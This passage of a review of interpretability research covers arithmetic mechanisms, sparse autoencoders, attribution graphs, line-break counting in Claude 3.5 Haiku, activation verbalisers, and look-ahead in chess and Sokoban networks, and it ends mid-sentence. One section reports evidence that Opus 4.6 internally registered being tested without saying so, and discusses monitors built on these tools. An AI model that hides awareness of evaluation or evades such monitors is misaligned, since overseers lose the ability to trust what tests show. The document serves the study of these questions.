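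*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) adds that neurons mostly keep the same type whether a problem appears in symbols, words or code, though less often for division. This suggests that the rules depend more on the quantities than on their written form.

Differences in method may explain some of the remaining disagreement. Researchers who fit sines and cosines will tend to describe waves, and those who sort neurons into types will tend to describe a collection of rules. Only a few of Lindsey and colleagues' features are active at a time, so their method might well divide a smooth circle into separate entries that look like a table. To show that GPT-J rotates anything, researchers would have to isolate the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't. *The Shape of Addition*, published in June 2026, still describes the mechanisms as "debated".

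Different models may add in different ways. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) trained models on addition from scratch and found that how numbers are split into tokens affects whether circles appear. If the answer spans several three-digit tokens, the model has to compute each token as a sum modulo 1,000, and it learns circles. If the answer is a single token, several strategies work, and the outcome varies with the training algorithm. These mechanisms therefore look strange partly because of how engineers chose to split numbers into tokens.

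### How people add without noticing

Nobody reports adding by trigonometry, so the rotations are an alien mechanism by the definition used here. Haiku's two paths are harder to classify. People memorise the sums of single digits, as Lindsey and colleagues point out, and many would say they worked out 36 + 59 by adding 60 and taking away 1. The unfamiliar part is getting the exact answer by finding a number near 92 that ends in 5.

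Psychologists have found a similar division between exact and approximate arithmetic in people. In 1991 Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen described a man with severe damage to the left side of his brain who could no longer tell that 2 + 2 = 5 was wrong but easily rejected 2 + 2 = 9. In 1999 Dehaene, Elizabeth Spelke and colleagues taught Russian–English bilinguals new sums in one of their languages. When tested in the other language, the bilinguals were slower to give exact answers but no slower to choose the closest approximate one. Exact sums seem to depend on memory for words in a way that estimates don't.

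People also seem to use something like the period-2 clock. In 1984 Krueger and Hallford found that adults reject a wrong sum faster if it is odd when it should be even, or the reverse. Few people would mention odd and even numbers if asked how they check a sum.

These parallels are limited. The experiments with odd and even numbers concern judging answers, not producing them, and none of the three studies shows people combining a rough size with an exact last digit. No study mentioned here has found hidden clocks for arithmetic in adults either. The nearest biological candidate is the grid cells that rats and other mammals use for navigation. These cells fire at regular intervals as the animal moves, with different spacings in different groups of cells. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest looking in language models for the kind of error correction that grid cells may provide.

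### Holding machines to a human standard

The philosopher Cameron Buckner uses "comparative bias" for the mistake of comparing another kind of mind with an idealised picture of the human one, which psychologists had already made with animals. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* comes close to this when it contrasts language models with children who learn to add in columns. People use the column method when they have a pencil or are being careful. A fairer comparison would be with adults who have a second or two to answer and nothing to write on, because they also do much of the work by remembering and estimating.

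Allowing for this bias, GPT-J is still poor at addition. It gets about a fifth of two-digit sums wrong, even after Kantamneni and Tegmark improved its results by adding an instruction to the prompt. That error rate would be just as poor if the model carried digits the way people do.

Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf describe a related error, "mechanistic chauvinism", which is denying that a system is really competent at solving a problem simply because people solve it differently. The clearest example would be to say that the network can't add modulo 113 just because it uses cosines. It trained on fewer than a third of the pairs and answered nearly all the others correctly, using a method that any mathematician would accept and that *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls a "clever algorithm".

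The charge fits Nikankin and colleagues less well. They call the bag of heuristics less robust than an algorithm because it makes mistakes and may not extend to new problems, which would be a fair criticism of a person too. Their contrast between heuristics and an algorithm is open to question. Thousands of small rules that covered every possible last digit and every size of answer would together be an algorithm, even if each rule looked crude alone. Researchers would have to test Llama on unfamiliar sums to learn whether its rules are that complete, since a description of individual neurons can't settle it.

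Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation shows how the same prejudice can work in a model's favour. A teacher who marked only the written working would give the model full credit for a method it hadn't used, and might mark down an honest explanation about numbers near 92 that end in 5.

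## Methods that find features before anyone names them

Nikankin and colleagues had to recognise a pattern in a neuron's activity before they could classify it. A sparse autoencoder first divides a network's activity into features, which researchers then name.

### From activity to features

Let $x$ be the residual stream at one token. A sparse autoencoder converts $x$ into a much longer list $f$, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild $x$ from that list:

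$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,f+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each entry of $f$ is the activity of one feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that this feature adds to the rebuilt vector $\hat x$. Training adjusts the parameters to minimise

$$\|x-\hat x\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes total activity, which pushes the autoencoder to use few features at a time, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Engineers usually fix the length of the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$, because otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by shrinking every activity and lengthening every column to compensate. A common variant called TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ most active features.

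No concept appears in these formulas, so researchers don't have to guess what the network represents before looking. *BehaviorBox* (2025) uses the same encoder and decoder to find kinds of text that one language model predicts better than another, and researchers don't have to suggest first where the models might differ.

The remaining guess is that features are directions and that few are active at once. The choice of training text matters too. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that if two features always occur together in the data, reconstruction alone can't reliably separate them. An autoencoder trained on text in which thunder always came with lightning might give them a single feature. The training also doesn't require features to make sense to people. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, stress that unreadable directions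 would satisfy the formula just as well.

The reconstruction is also imperfect. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (Bushnaq, 2024) estimates that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a language model usually made it only about as good at predicting text as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. So the features can look sensible and still leave out a good deal of what the model uses.

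### From features to an attribution graph

A sparse autoencoder describes activity at one place in the network, which isn't enough to show how one feature leads to another. The replacement model behind an attribution graph therefore uses a transcoder, a related network that learns to predict the MLPs' outputs from their inputs, again through features that are mostly inactive.

The researchers then run a prompt and hold the attention patterns and rescaling steps at the values they had on that prompt. Everything between two features is now addition and multiplication by fixed numbers. The influence of an earlier feature $s$ on a later feature $t$ is

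$$A_{s\to t}=f_s\,\big(e_t^{\top}J\,d_s\big)$$

where $f_s$ is the activity of $s$, $d_s$ is the direction it writes, $e_t$ is the direction that $t$ reads, and the matrix $J$ describes how the frozen network carries information from one to the other. With invented numbers, if a Texas feature has an activity of 3 and each unit adds 0.5 to the input of a feature for "Austin", the arrow between them has a strength of 1.5. The arrows into a feature add up to its total input, apart from a constant. Whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce enters the graph as an error term, which can influence later features but has no interpretation.

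Šekrst and Geld compare the replacement model to the model organisms of biology, where researchers study a mouse and draw conclusions about people. Two mechanisms can produce the same output, so the replacement model's features need not correspond to anything in the original model. Šekrst and Geld accept that interventions reduce the problem. When researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, Claude 3.5 Haiku itself output "Sacramento", though the features they swapped were still the transcoder's.

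### Knowing when to start a new line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) allows an unusually direct comparison because the researchers tried the older methods first, without success. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in fixed-width text, such as old emails and court rulings. In their main example, lines hold up to 50 characters, the current line has reached 42, and the next word is "aluminum." The word needs ten characters, including its space and full stop, so it has to go on the next line. The model receives only tokens, which don't come with a count of their letters.

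Introspection is little help here. Someone writing a birthday card just sees that they are running out of room. If asked for a method, they would probably suggest counting the letters, which implies a single running total.

The researchers began by training probes and patching activations without looking at a graph, and in hindsight they list three mistakes. They didn't know what to look for, because they hadn't separated the number of characters so far from the line width, and some of their probes targeted a mixture of the two. They didn't know where to look, because they hadn't expected the model to represent the width only at the newline tokens. They also used probes that assumed a count lies along a straight line.

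An attribution graph showed the distinctions the researchers had missed. It contained features for the current position in the line and for the width of the previous line. Together, these activated features for the number of characters remaining, which combined with features for the planned word "aluminum" to predict a newline. Two of the position features were active at the last word before the break, one for character counts of about 35 to 55 and the other for about 45 to 65.

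To find the rest, Gurnee and colleagues wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged each feature's activity at every character count. They found ten features, each active over a range of counts. The ranges overlapped, so most counts had two active features, and the ranges were wider at higher counts. This suggested that the features were pieces of something continuous.

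### A straight line through a curve

The researchers averaged the model's activity at each count from 1 to 150. Six directions captured 95 per cent of the variation among these averages, and within those six dimensions the averages formed a long, twisting curve.

A linear probe had nevertheless predicted the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect. A probe can do this as long as the curve keeps rising along one direction, so its accuracy doesn't reveal the curve's full shape. Similarly, the height of a step on a spiral staircase predicts its number perfectly, but the heights alone don't show that the staircase turns.

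A straight line fits the count about as accurately as probes that don't assume one. If all 150 counts were equally common, an $R^2$ of 0.985 would leave a typical error of about five characters. Gurnee and colleagues also trained probes with a separate output for every count, and their typical error was five characters too. But the straight line doesn't show how the model uses the count.

Suppose the model stored both the count $i$ and the line width $k$ as distances along a line. An attention head multiplies queries by keys, so its score would be proportional to $ik$. For a count of 42 and a width of 50, the product is 2,100, with 8 characters left. For a count of 60 and a width of 150, it is 9,000, with 90 left. A high score therefore wouldn't mean that the line was nearly full. If the two numbers are angles on a circle, however, a head can rotate one of them by a fixed amount and produce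 the score

$$\cos\big(w(i+\epsilon-k)\big)$$

where $w$ is the angle for each character. This peaks when exactly $\epsilon$ characters remain, whatever the width of the line, as long as the numbers don't go all the way round the circle.

The model's curves are more complicated than circles, but Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that use the same principle. Each head rotates the curve for the count relative to the curve for the width, so that every count lines up with a slightly larger width. The head attends strongly to the previous newline when the current line is almost full. One such head couldn't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so the model uses several with different offsets and adds their outputs.

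The six dimensions also help with precision. To keep 150 counts distinguishable along a line, the model would need very long vectors for the high counts, and transformers handle very long vectors badly. On a winding curve, the vectors can have similar lengths and still be far enough apart to distinguish.

The last step is simpler. Late in the network, the model represents the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary separates the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real data, that boundary had a 91 per cent chance of ranking a place where the line should break above one where it shouldn't.

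Even the character count is an estimate rather than a running total. Five heads in the first layer produce it with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and adding the important second-layer heads raises this to 0.97. Roughly, these heads use the distance from the last newline to estimate how many tokens the line contains, multiply by about four characters per token, and correct for unusually long or short tokens.

### Changing the model's count

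Gurnee and colleagues tested the six-dimensional space by removing it from an early layer. Predictions got much worse when the next token was a newline and hardly changed otherwise. They then replaced the part of the activity representing 42 characters with the average for other counts, at the last two tokens and in three layers. This changed whether the model broke the line, even when they altered only the six dimensions. A linear probe would also have detected a curve that merely correlated with the count, but altering such a curve would not have changed the line breaks.

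They also predicted a new kind of mistake. Some heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one attend instead to "@@" in records of changes to computer code, where the line count might sensibly start from that marker. When the researchers put "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the length of the line, the same heads attended to it and the model no longer favoured a newline. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect, and the few that badly disrupted the prediction were mostly related to code. The researchers compare this to a visual illusion, in which a normally useful cue misleads the viewer.

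The features also resemble cells in the brain. Place cells in mice are active when the animal is at a particular location, and boundary cells when it is at a particular distance from a wall. The features cover wider ranges at higher counts, which parallels how animals perceive number. Gurnee and colleagues call these analogies imperfect. A person breaking a line relies on sight, so the model's counting resembles an animal's navigation rather than a person's way of wrapping text. The mechanism is still alien in the sense defined earlier, because nobody reports rotating a curve to find the end of a line.

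There is less evidence from other models. Gurnee and colleagues published attribution graphs of a line-breaking prompt for the open models Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3 4B, but worked out the geometry only in Haiku. In January 2026, HarmlessAI's *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* repeated part of the work on open models, including Llama 3.1 8B, and presented its results as contrary to Anthropic's demonstration. It is therefore too early to conclude that language models in general use a curve like Haiku's to keep track of a line.

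### Where human judgement returned

The unsupervised features still had to be interpreted. Gurnee and colleagues found dozens that seemed vaguely related to newlines, but couldn't tell these apart by reading the passages that activated them. The features' roles became clear only on the specially wrapped text, where the researchers could vary the width and plot each feature against the count. They had to choose those variables themselves, but the graph had helped them find better candidates, much as Othello-GPT's alternating neurons helped researchers find better labels for the discs.

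Ten features described the curve quite accurately, but the assumption of sparsity had also made one smooth quantity look like ten separate facts. Gurnee and colleagues call this a "complexity tax" and removed it by looking for the curve directly, which they could do because a count is easy to vary and measure. Nobody knows how to plot most of the things a language model represents along a scale from 1 to 150, so the researchers want methods that find such shapes without anyone specifying what to plot.

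### A feature with holes

The sparsity penalty sometimes produces features that don't match any sensible concept. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) describes features that seem to stand for "starts with S" but don't activate on certain words, such as "short". This happens because the feature for "short" has absorbed the information about the word's first letter.

A small calculation shows why. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" as a direction $u$ and the word "short" as a perpendicular direction $v$, both of length 1. The activity for most S-words contains $u$, while the activity for "short" contains $u+v$. An autoencoder could learn $u$ and $v$ separately, or it could learn $u$ for every S-word except "short" and the combined direction $(u+v)/\sqrt2$ for "short" alone.

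| Word | Activity | Penalty with separate features | Penalty with absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| snake | $u$ | 1 | 1 |
| short | $u+v$ | 1 + 1 = 2 | √2 ≈ 1.41 |

Both solutions rebuild the activity perfectly, so training favours the one with the lower penalty. Absorption also uses one feature for "short" instead of two, so it can occur in TopK autoencoders too. In Chanin and colleagues' simulations, the general feature sometimes stayed weakly active instead of switching off. This partial absorption appeared even when the specific feature occasionally occurred without the general one.

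*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, notes that the same thing can happen whenever one concept implies another. An autoencoder might learn one feature for pigs and another for mammals other than pigs. Someone who took the second feature at face value might conclude that the model had an alien concept, even though the sparsity penalty caused the exclusion of pigs. A strange-looking feature is therefore weak evidence that the model itself uses strange categories.

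Researchers detect the problem using a concept they already know. They train a probe to recognise the first letter of a word, find the features that best predict that letter, and look for words where those features don't fully capture the letter and other features supply the rest. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test from letters to families of concepts. The test still requires someone to think of the concept and be able to check which words it covers, so if a feature stands for something no one has thought of, nobody would notice where it falls short.

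### Different features from the same model

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same activity and changed only the random numbers from which training starts. Autoencoders with 131,000 features, trained on one of the MLPs in Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 per cent of their features. The same instability appeared in three language models, at several layers and with two collections of text. Autoencoders with the penalty in the formula above were more stable than TopK ones, even at the same level of sparsity.

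Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder usefully divides up the model's activity but doesn't give a complete list of the features the model uses. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that good functional behaviour doesn't guarantee reproducible features. Some features may be more stable than others. Gurnee and colleagues found character-count features with very similar ranges in dictionaries of different sizes, although larger dictionaries sometimes split a range by line width. Researchers who base a claim on a feature could check whether that feature reappears after retraining. A claim about a curve or a subspace may hold even if the features that divide it change.

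### Labels written by a language model

The dictionary that Gurnee and colleagues used has ten million features, far too many for people to label. In 2023, OpenAI researchers automated the labeling of neurons in GPT-2. They gave passages that activated a neuron to a stronger language model, asked it to describe the neuron, and scored the description by how well it predicted the neuron's activity on other text. Others later applied the method to autoencoder features.

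Automated labelling removes the influence of a researcher's hopes for a particular feature, but it keeps human vocabulary because the labelling model learned its words from people. The model gives each feature the closest English phrase, even when the fit is poor. Šekrst and Geld note that the score can't distinguish a label for what a feature does from a label for something that tends to occur alongside it. *AbsTopK* (2025) left such scores out of its evaluation because others had questioned their reliability.

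Labels of this kind also describe what activates a feature or neuron, which may differ from what it contributes to the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the name "John" both in a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The two prompts have little in common, so a person studying the neuron's inputs might call it incoherent, although its output makes the connection obvious. The neuron's automated description doesn't mention John.

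*SAEVerbalizer* (2026) describes a feature without example passages by feeding the feature's direction into a language model fine-tuned to describe such directions. This removes the influence of the choice of passages, which affected the labels in the BERT experiment. The method still depends on the assumption that a short phrase can describe the feature, and the model must learn from explanations of other features.

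In 2025, Belinda Li and colleagues fine-tuned language models to explain their own computations by describing their features and predicting the effects of interventions on their activity or prompt. They used the results of ordinary interpretability experiments as the correct answers. A model generally learned to explain itself better than other models learned to explain it. This is close to the standard Nisbett and Wilson set for people, whose self-reports had to be more accurate than an outsider's guess. Researchers no longer need to interpret each feature of a model trained this way, but its explanations still depend on the categories used in the experiments that supplied its answers.

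### Translating activity into English

The natural language autoencoder that found "rabbit" in Claude Opus 4.6 replaces the list of features with a few short paragraphs. One copy of the model, the verbaliser, turns an activity vector $h$ into a description $z$, and a shortened copy, the reconstructor, turns $z$ back into a vector $\hat h(z)$. Training reduces the average of

$$\|h-\hat h(z)\|^2$$

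over many vectors and descriptions. In the three Claude models that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested, the rebuilt vectors captured 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activity.

This method doesn't assume that activity divides into a fixed list of features or that few are active at once. It also needs no separate naming stage. Its great advantage is suggesting ideas nobody would have thought to test. An early version of Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the user's supposed native language well before any obvious clue appeared. That led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

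Before the main training, both copies learn from summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each vector. These summaries are a guess at what the model is representing at that point, and their style of short paragraphs with headings lasts to the end of training. When the researchers skipped this stage, some runs produced garbled text even though the reconstruction improved. The method's output reads like a person's account because training starts from one model's version of such an account, and a further penalty discourages the output from drifting from it.

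Good reconstruction doesn't show that a description is true. Šekrst and Geld imagine a description with two parts. The first is that a vector is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second is that the vector is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to rebuild the vector, so the second could be false or missing without affecting the score. Chalnev's early version of the method, discussed in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), produced descriptions that picked out the right vector from 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time. But ordinary linear probes were better at classifying the same vectors, and Chalnev took the high match rate mainly as a sign that the cycle from vector to description and back worked.

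Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions contain inventions. Given a text about a historical dynasty, a description may name a king the text never mentions. They found that deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, which offers some reassurance, though the effect was noisy. Deleting a false claim on a related subject also did more harm than deleting an irrelevant one. Šekrst and Geld argue that we should expect this if the reconstructor rewards closeness to the subject rather than accuracy. All of these claims were about the text, where researchers can check them, and nobody ran the same test on claims about what the model was doing.

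Descriptions of what a model believes are the hardest to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised when it was being tested. In 10 of 16 sets of tests, more than 5 per cent of transcripts had at least one description that referred to a test, and in 7 of those sets the model never mentioned it in writing. When the researchers made the prompts more realistic, such descriptions became less common or stayed about as frequent. Šekrst and Geld reply that the model's internal activity might represent an artificial-looking prompt or the format of a benchmark, and that it would respond to the changes in the same way if it did. The experiments do show that something in the activity distinguishes tests from ordinary use, but "believes it is being tested" is one human description of it and goes further than the evidence.

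Šekrst and Geld themselves make the comparison with human introspection, citing Nisbett and Wilson and the choice-blindness experiments. The experimenters who swapped the photographs could tell that participants' explanations were false only because they had a separate record of each choice. For the same reason, Šekrst and Geld want to separate statements that identify a vector from statements about its role, and to mark the statements about its role as hypotheses until an intervention has tested them. They also point out that the verbaliser interprets a stored vector after the fact, unlike Ericsson and Simon's participants, who thought aloud.

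Some newer methods try to make the text easier to check. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) reconstruct the passage that produced a vector, then have a separate model answer questions about the reconstruction. People can read the reconstruction, and the method recovered the gist of passages up to 17.1 percentage points more often than the best alternative. But this tests only what the vector retains from the input, and the model might be computing other things as well. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) proposes training the model under study so that its activity is easier to decode. That could make monitoring more reliable, but it would also change the network that researchers wanted to explain.

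The Jacobian lens is simpler because it converts activity at a middle layer into tokens with a single linear map, and no model writes sentences. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the lens by discarding groups of activity that gave poor readings, and found that it then revealed intermediate steps in the model's reasoning more reliably. The lens leaves less room for invention, but it can only show an idea that has a token close to it.

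### Anthropic's change of priorities

In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-standing aim of fully explaining networks by breaking them into components. The team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models can increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it riskier to rely on what they write. Another is that investigators of real incidents want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Anthropic already uses production monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, although the team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence. A year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move from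 ambitious reverse engineering towards solving immediate problems.

The change is understandable, but it gives human concepts a larger role. An approximate English description of the activity may be enough for an investigator who needs to know whether anything in it resembles deception. That kind of description would be a poor way to discover the counting curve. At the end of a line, it might well mention that the text is about to wrap, but it would give a reader no reason to suspect that attention heads were rotating the curve.

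### Taking apart the weights, or leaving the neurons alone

All of these methods start from activity. In 2025, Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues developed methods that divide up the network's parameters instead. One version writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts,

$$W=\sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}$$

where $v_c$ is the direction a part reads and $u_c$ the direction it writes. Training looks for parts that add up to the original weights and of which only a few are needed on any one input. If switching off the others leaves the output unchanged, the remaining parts should be the ones that do the work.

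Decomposing the weights in this way removes the assumption that a network's basic units are directions in its activity. It also reduces the worry that researchers are studying a substitute for the network, because the parts have to add up to the real weights. The method still requires a form of sparsity, in that few parts can matter at a time, and somebody still has to interpret each part by looking at the inputs for which it matters. The early demonstrations used small networks whose mechanisms were already known. That is a sensible way to test the method, but the results give little evidence of how well it works on a large language model.

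Other researchers now question whether the neurons needed replacing. Cammarata, who helped to describe InceptionV1's cat-and-car neuron in 2020, revisits it in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. The neuron is one of the best-known reasons for thinking that networks pack unrelated concepts together, but Cammarata now blames InceptionV1's confusing neurons on problems with its architecture and on weak tools. With ordinary design improvements, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report that neurons in language models also have concise descriptions that predict when they will be active. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

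Working with neurons removes the second network, along with its penalty, its holes and its dependence on random starting points. A person, or a model trained on what people write, must still judge what counts as a concise description. The approach may also suit some mechanisms better than others. Attention heads build the curve that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to count characters, so a researcher who studied only the MLP neurons might find some that respond near the end of a line without discovering how the model computed that the end was near.

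## Game-playing networks: familiar search and unfamiliar concepts

A person who names a feature, or judges that a neuron has a concise description, can only use concepts they already have. This could be a serious limitation with a network that outperforms people, because its success might depend on distinctions that nobody has made. Chess is a good place to look for such distinctions because centuries of books and recorded games show which concepts players have, and strong programs can check whether an unfamiliar move is good.

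DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing a human game, and plays better than any person. Its network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the final result. A search procedure uses the network to explore possible continuations before the system chooses a move. A language model could get human concepts from its training text, but AlphaZero would have had to arrive at them independently.

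### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, tested the network without its search. They chose concepts that a program can compute from a position. Some came from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, a conventional engine that relies on human chess knowledge. They programmed 116 others, such as whether a pawn is pinned to the king. They trained linear probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games, at every layer and at many stages of AlphaZero's training.

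Many of the concepts became readable as the network learned. Probes usually did poorly on the raw position and on an untrained network, so their later success reflects what training added. In the study's 2021 preprint, the researchers report that from step 64,000 of the million training steps onwards, probes beyond the tenth of the 20 layers predicted Stockfish's overall score with an $R^2$ above 0.75. They also predicted AlphaZero's own estimate of the result from the difference between the two sides' counts of each kind of piece. The weights this gave the pieces came close to the values beginners learn, in which a queen is worth nine pawns.

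Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the researchers, compared games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training before seeing the other results. He thought the earliest version misjudged the value of pieces, and that later ones improved mainly in judging attacks on the king. The probes and the piece values suggested much the same order of learning.

AlphaZero's openings developed differently from people's. It began with all 20 first moves about equally likely, then narrowed its choice. The earliest recorded players nearly always moved the king's pawn two squares, and later players gradually tried other moves. AlphaZero's openings also differed between training runs. One popular reply to the Ruy Lopez had a probability of 93 per cent in one run and less than 6 per cent in another.

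The human concepts also cover only part of the network. Probes could detect most of them within the first ten layers, after which accuracy levelled off or fell. When McGrath and colleagues divided up the network's activity without using labels, they couldn't explain most of what they found in the later layers. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) report a similar decline in a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in early layers but only 50 to 65 per cent in deeper ones, which they describe as a drift towards "alien representations".

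A falling score is weak evidence for that description. The later layers have to produce a move, so they may discard information that earlier layers have already used. They may also store it in a form that linear probes can't read, as Othello-GPT did with the colours of the discs.

### Looking ahead in chess and Sokoban

McGrath and colleagues found some signs that AlphaZero's network represents possible future moves. One probe could detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move. In all 12 positions where another probe, for Stockfish's score, most overrated White, White could take Black's queen. But these findings are correlations, and they concern only a single move.

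Chess players often describe their thinking as a sequence of moves: I move there, they capture, then I give checkmate. A network might instead recognise patterns in the current position without representing any later move. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested for look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. They used only its network, which is rated above 2600 on the website Lichess even without search. The network is a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so researchers can look for information about a move in the tokens for the squares involved.

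The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles that have a single winning move and kept the 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker version didn't. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, its activity at h4 should affect whether it plays the knight move.

To test this with activation patching, the researchers made a second version of each puzzle with one small change, such as an extra piece. They picked changes that greatly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's, so that simple pattern recognition would have little effect on the results. They then copied Leela's activations on the altered puzzle into its run on the original, one square at a time, and measured the change in the log odds of the right move, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$.

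In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) reduced the log odds by an average of 1.88, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The researchers expected large effects at the altered square and at the first move's destination. Patching the most influential of the remaining 61 squares in each puzzle reduced the log odds by an average of only 0.55, enough to lower 50 per cent to 37 per cent.

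Jenner and colleagues also found an attention head that often moves information from the third move's destination to the first move's. Zeroing that attention weight, one of about 1.5 million in the network, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights had much less effect. A simple probe identified the best third move 92 per cent of the time.

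This is strong evidence of look-ahead, but it comes from puzzles that the researchers selected as likely to require it. The selection also favoured sacrifices. The opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move in 83 per cent of the selected puzzles, compared with 47 per cent of the original ones, and the effects were weaker when it landed elsewhere. The square of the opponent's reply also mattered less than a player's account would suggest. Jenner and colleagues think this may be because the reply is usually obvious, but they aren't sure. Cruz (2025) extended the work in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* and found that Leela can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and along more than one line of play, though this varies greatly between positions.

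Even when the network looks ahead successfully, it may not play the move it finds. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move Leela would choose if its later layers added nothing. They found 8,648 difficult puzzles in which the right move ranked first at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. Jenner and colleagues' tests gave similar results on these puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects, so the look-ahead hadn't failed. In 87 per cent of the puzzles the solution involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. When the researchers steered it away from concepts associated with safe play, it solved 72 per cent of the puzzles.

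Quiet moves are usually better than sacrifices, so training could have taught the late layers to favour them. This explanation is simpler than the one a chess player might recognise, losing one's nerve. A researcher who had found the look-ahead and investigated no further would have predicted the wrong move in thousands of positions.

Researchers have also found planning in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level impossible. In 2025 Thomas Bush and colleagues studied an agent that had learned the game by trial and error, with no built-in search and no separate model of what its actions would do. They trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it.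 Together, the predictions form a map of the route the agent will take.

Bush and colleagues then used the probes' directions to steer the agent, and could often make it follow a route it would not otherwise have chosen. The agent's plans also became more accurate when it had extra time to compute before its first move. People who have solved the puzzle themselves would probably expect the agent to plan and to benefit from extra time, but they would be less likely to predict how its plans form. The network extends routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, in several parts of the board at once, whereas someone solving a level would more likely report trying one route after another.

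### Concepts missing from human games

All of these studies began with something people already understood. Jenner and colleagues say they knew what reasoning to look for because people know how to build chess engines by hand. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025; first preprint 2023) looked instead for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack.

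They represent a concept as a direction $v$ in the network's activity. To find one without a label, they start from a position and compare the line of play that AlphaZero's search prefers with a worse line that it also examined. If $z_t^+$ and $z_t^-$ are the network's activities after $t$ moves of the better and worse lines, they look for

$$\min \|v\|_1\quad\text{such that}\quad v^{\top}z_t^{+}\ge v^{\top}z_t^{-}\ \text{ for every } t$$

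Minimising $\|v\|_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $v$, keeps most entries at zero. The inequality has to hold by some margin, or a vector of zeros would satisfy it. The resulting direction is more active throughout the better line, so it may represent something the plan is meant to achieve. The researchers reversed the inequality to look for things the plan avoids. To favour advanced ideas, they used positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move.

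The method produces many directions, some of which represent familiar concepts or apply to only one position. Schut and colleagues checked whether another network could learn each concept. They collected other positions where the same direction distinguished the better line from the worse one. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20 per cent of these positions, trained it on some of them and tested it on the rest. Training on these positions helped much more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

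Next, they tested whether each concept was new to people. They ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network and found the main directions of activity for each set. A concept passed if AlphaZero's directions could rebuild $v$ more accurately than the same number of human directions:

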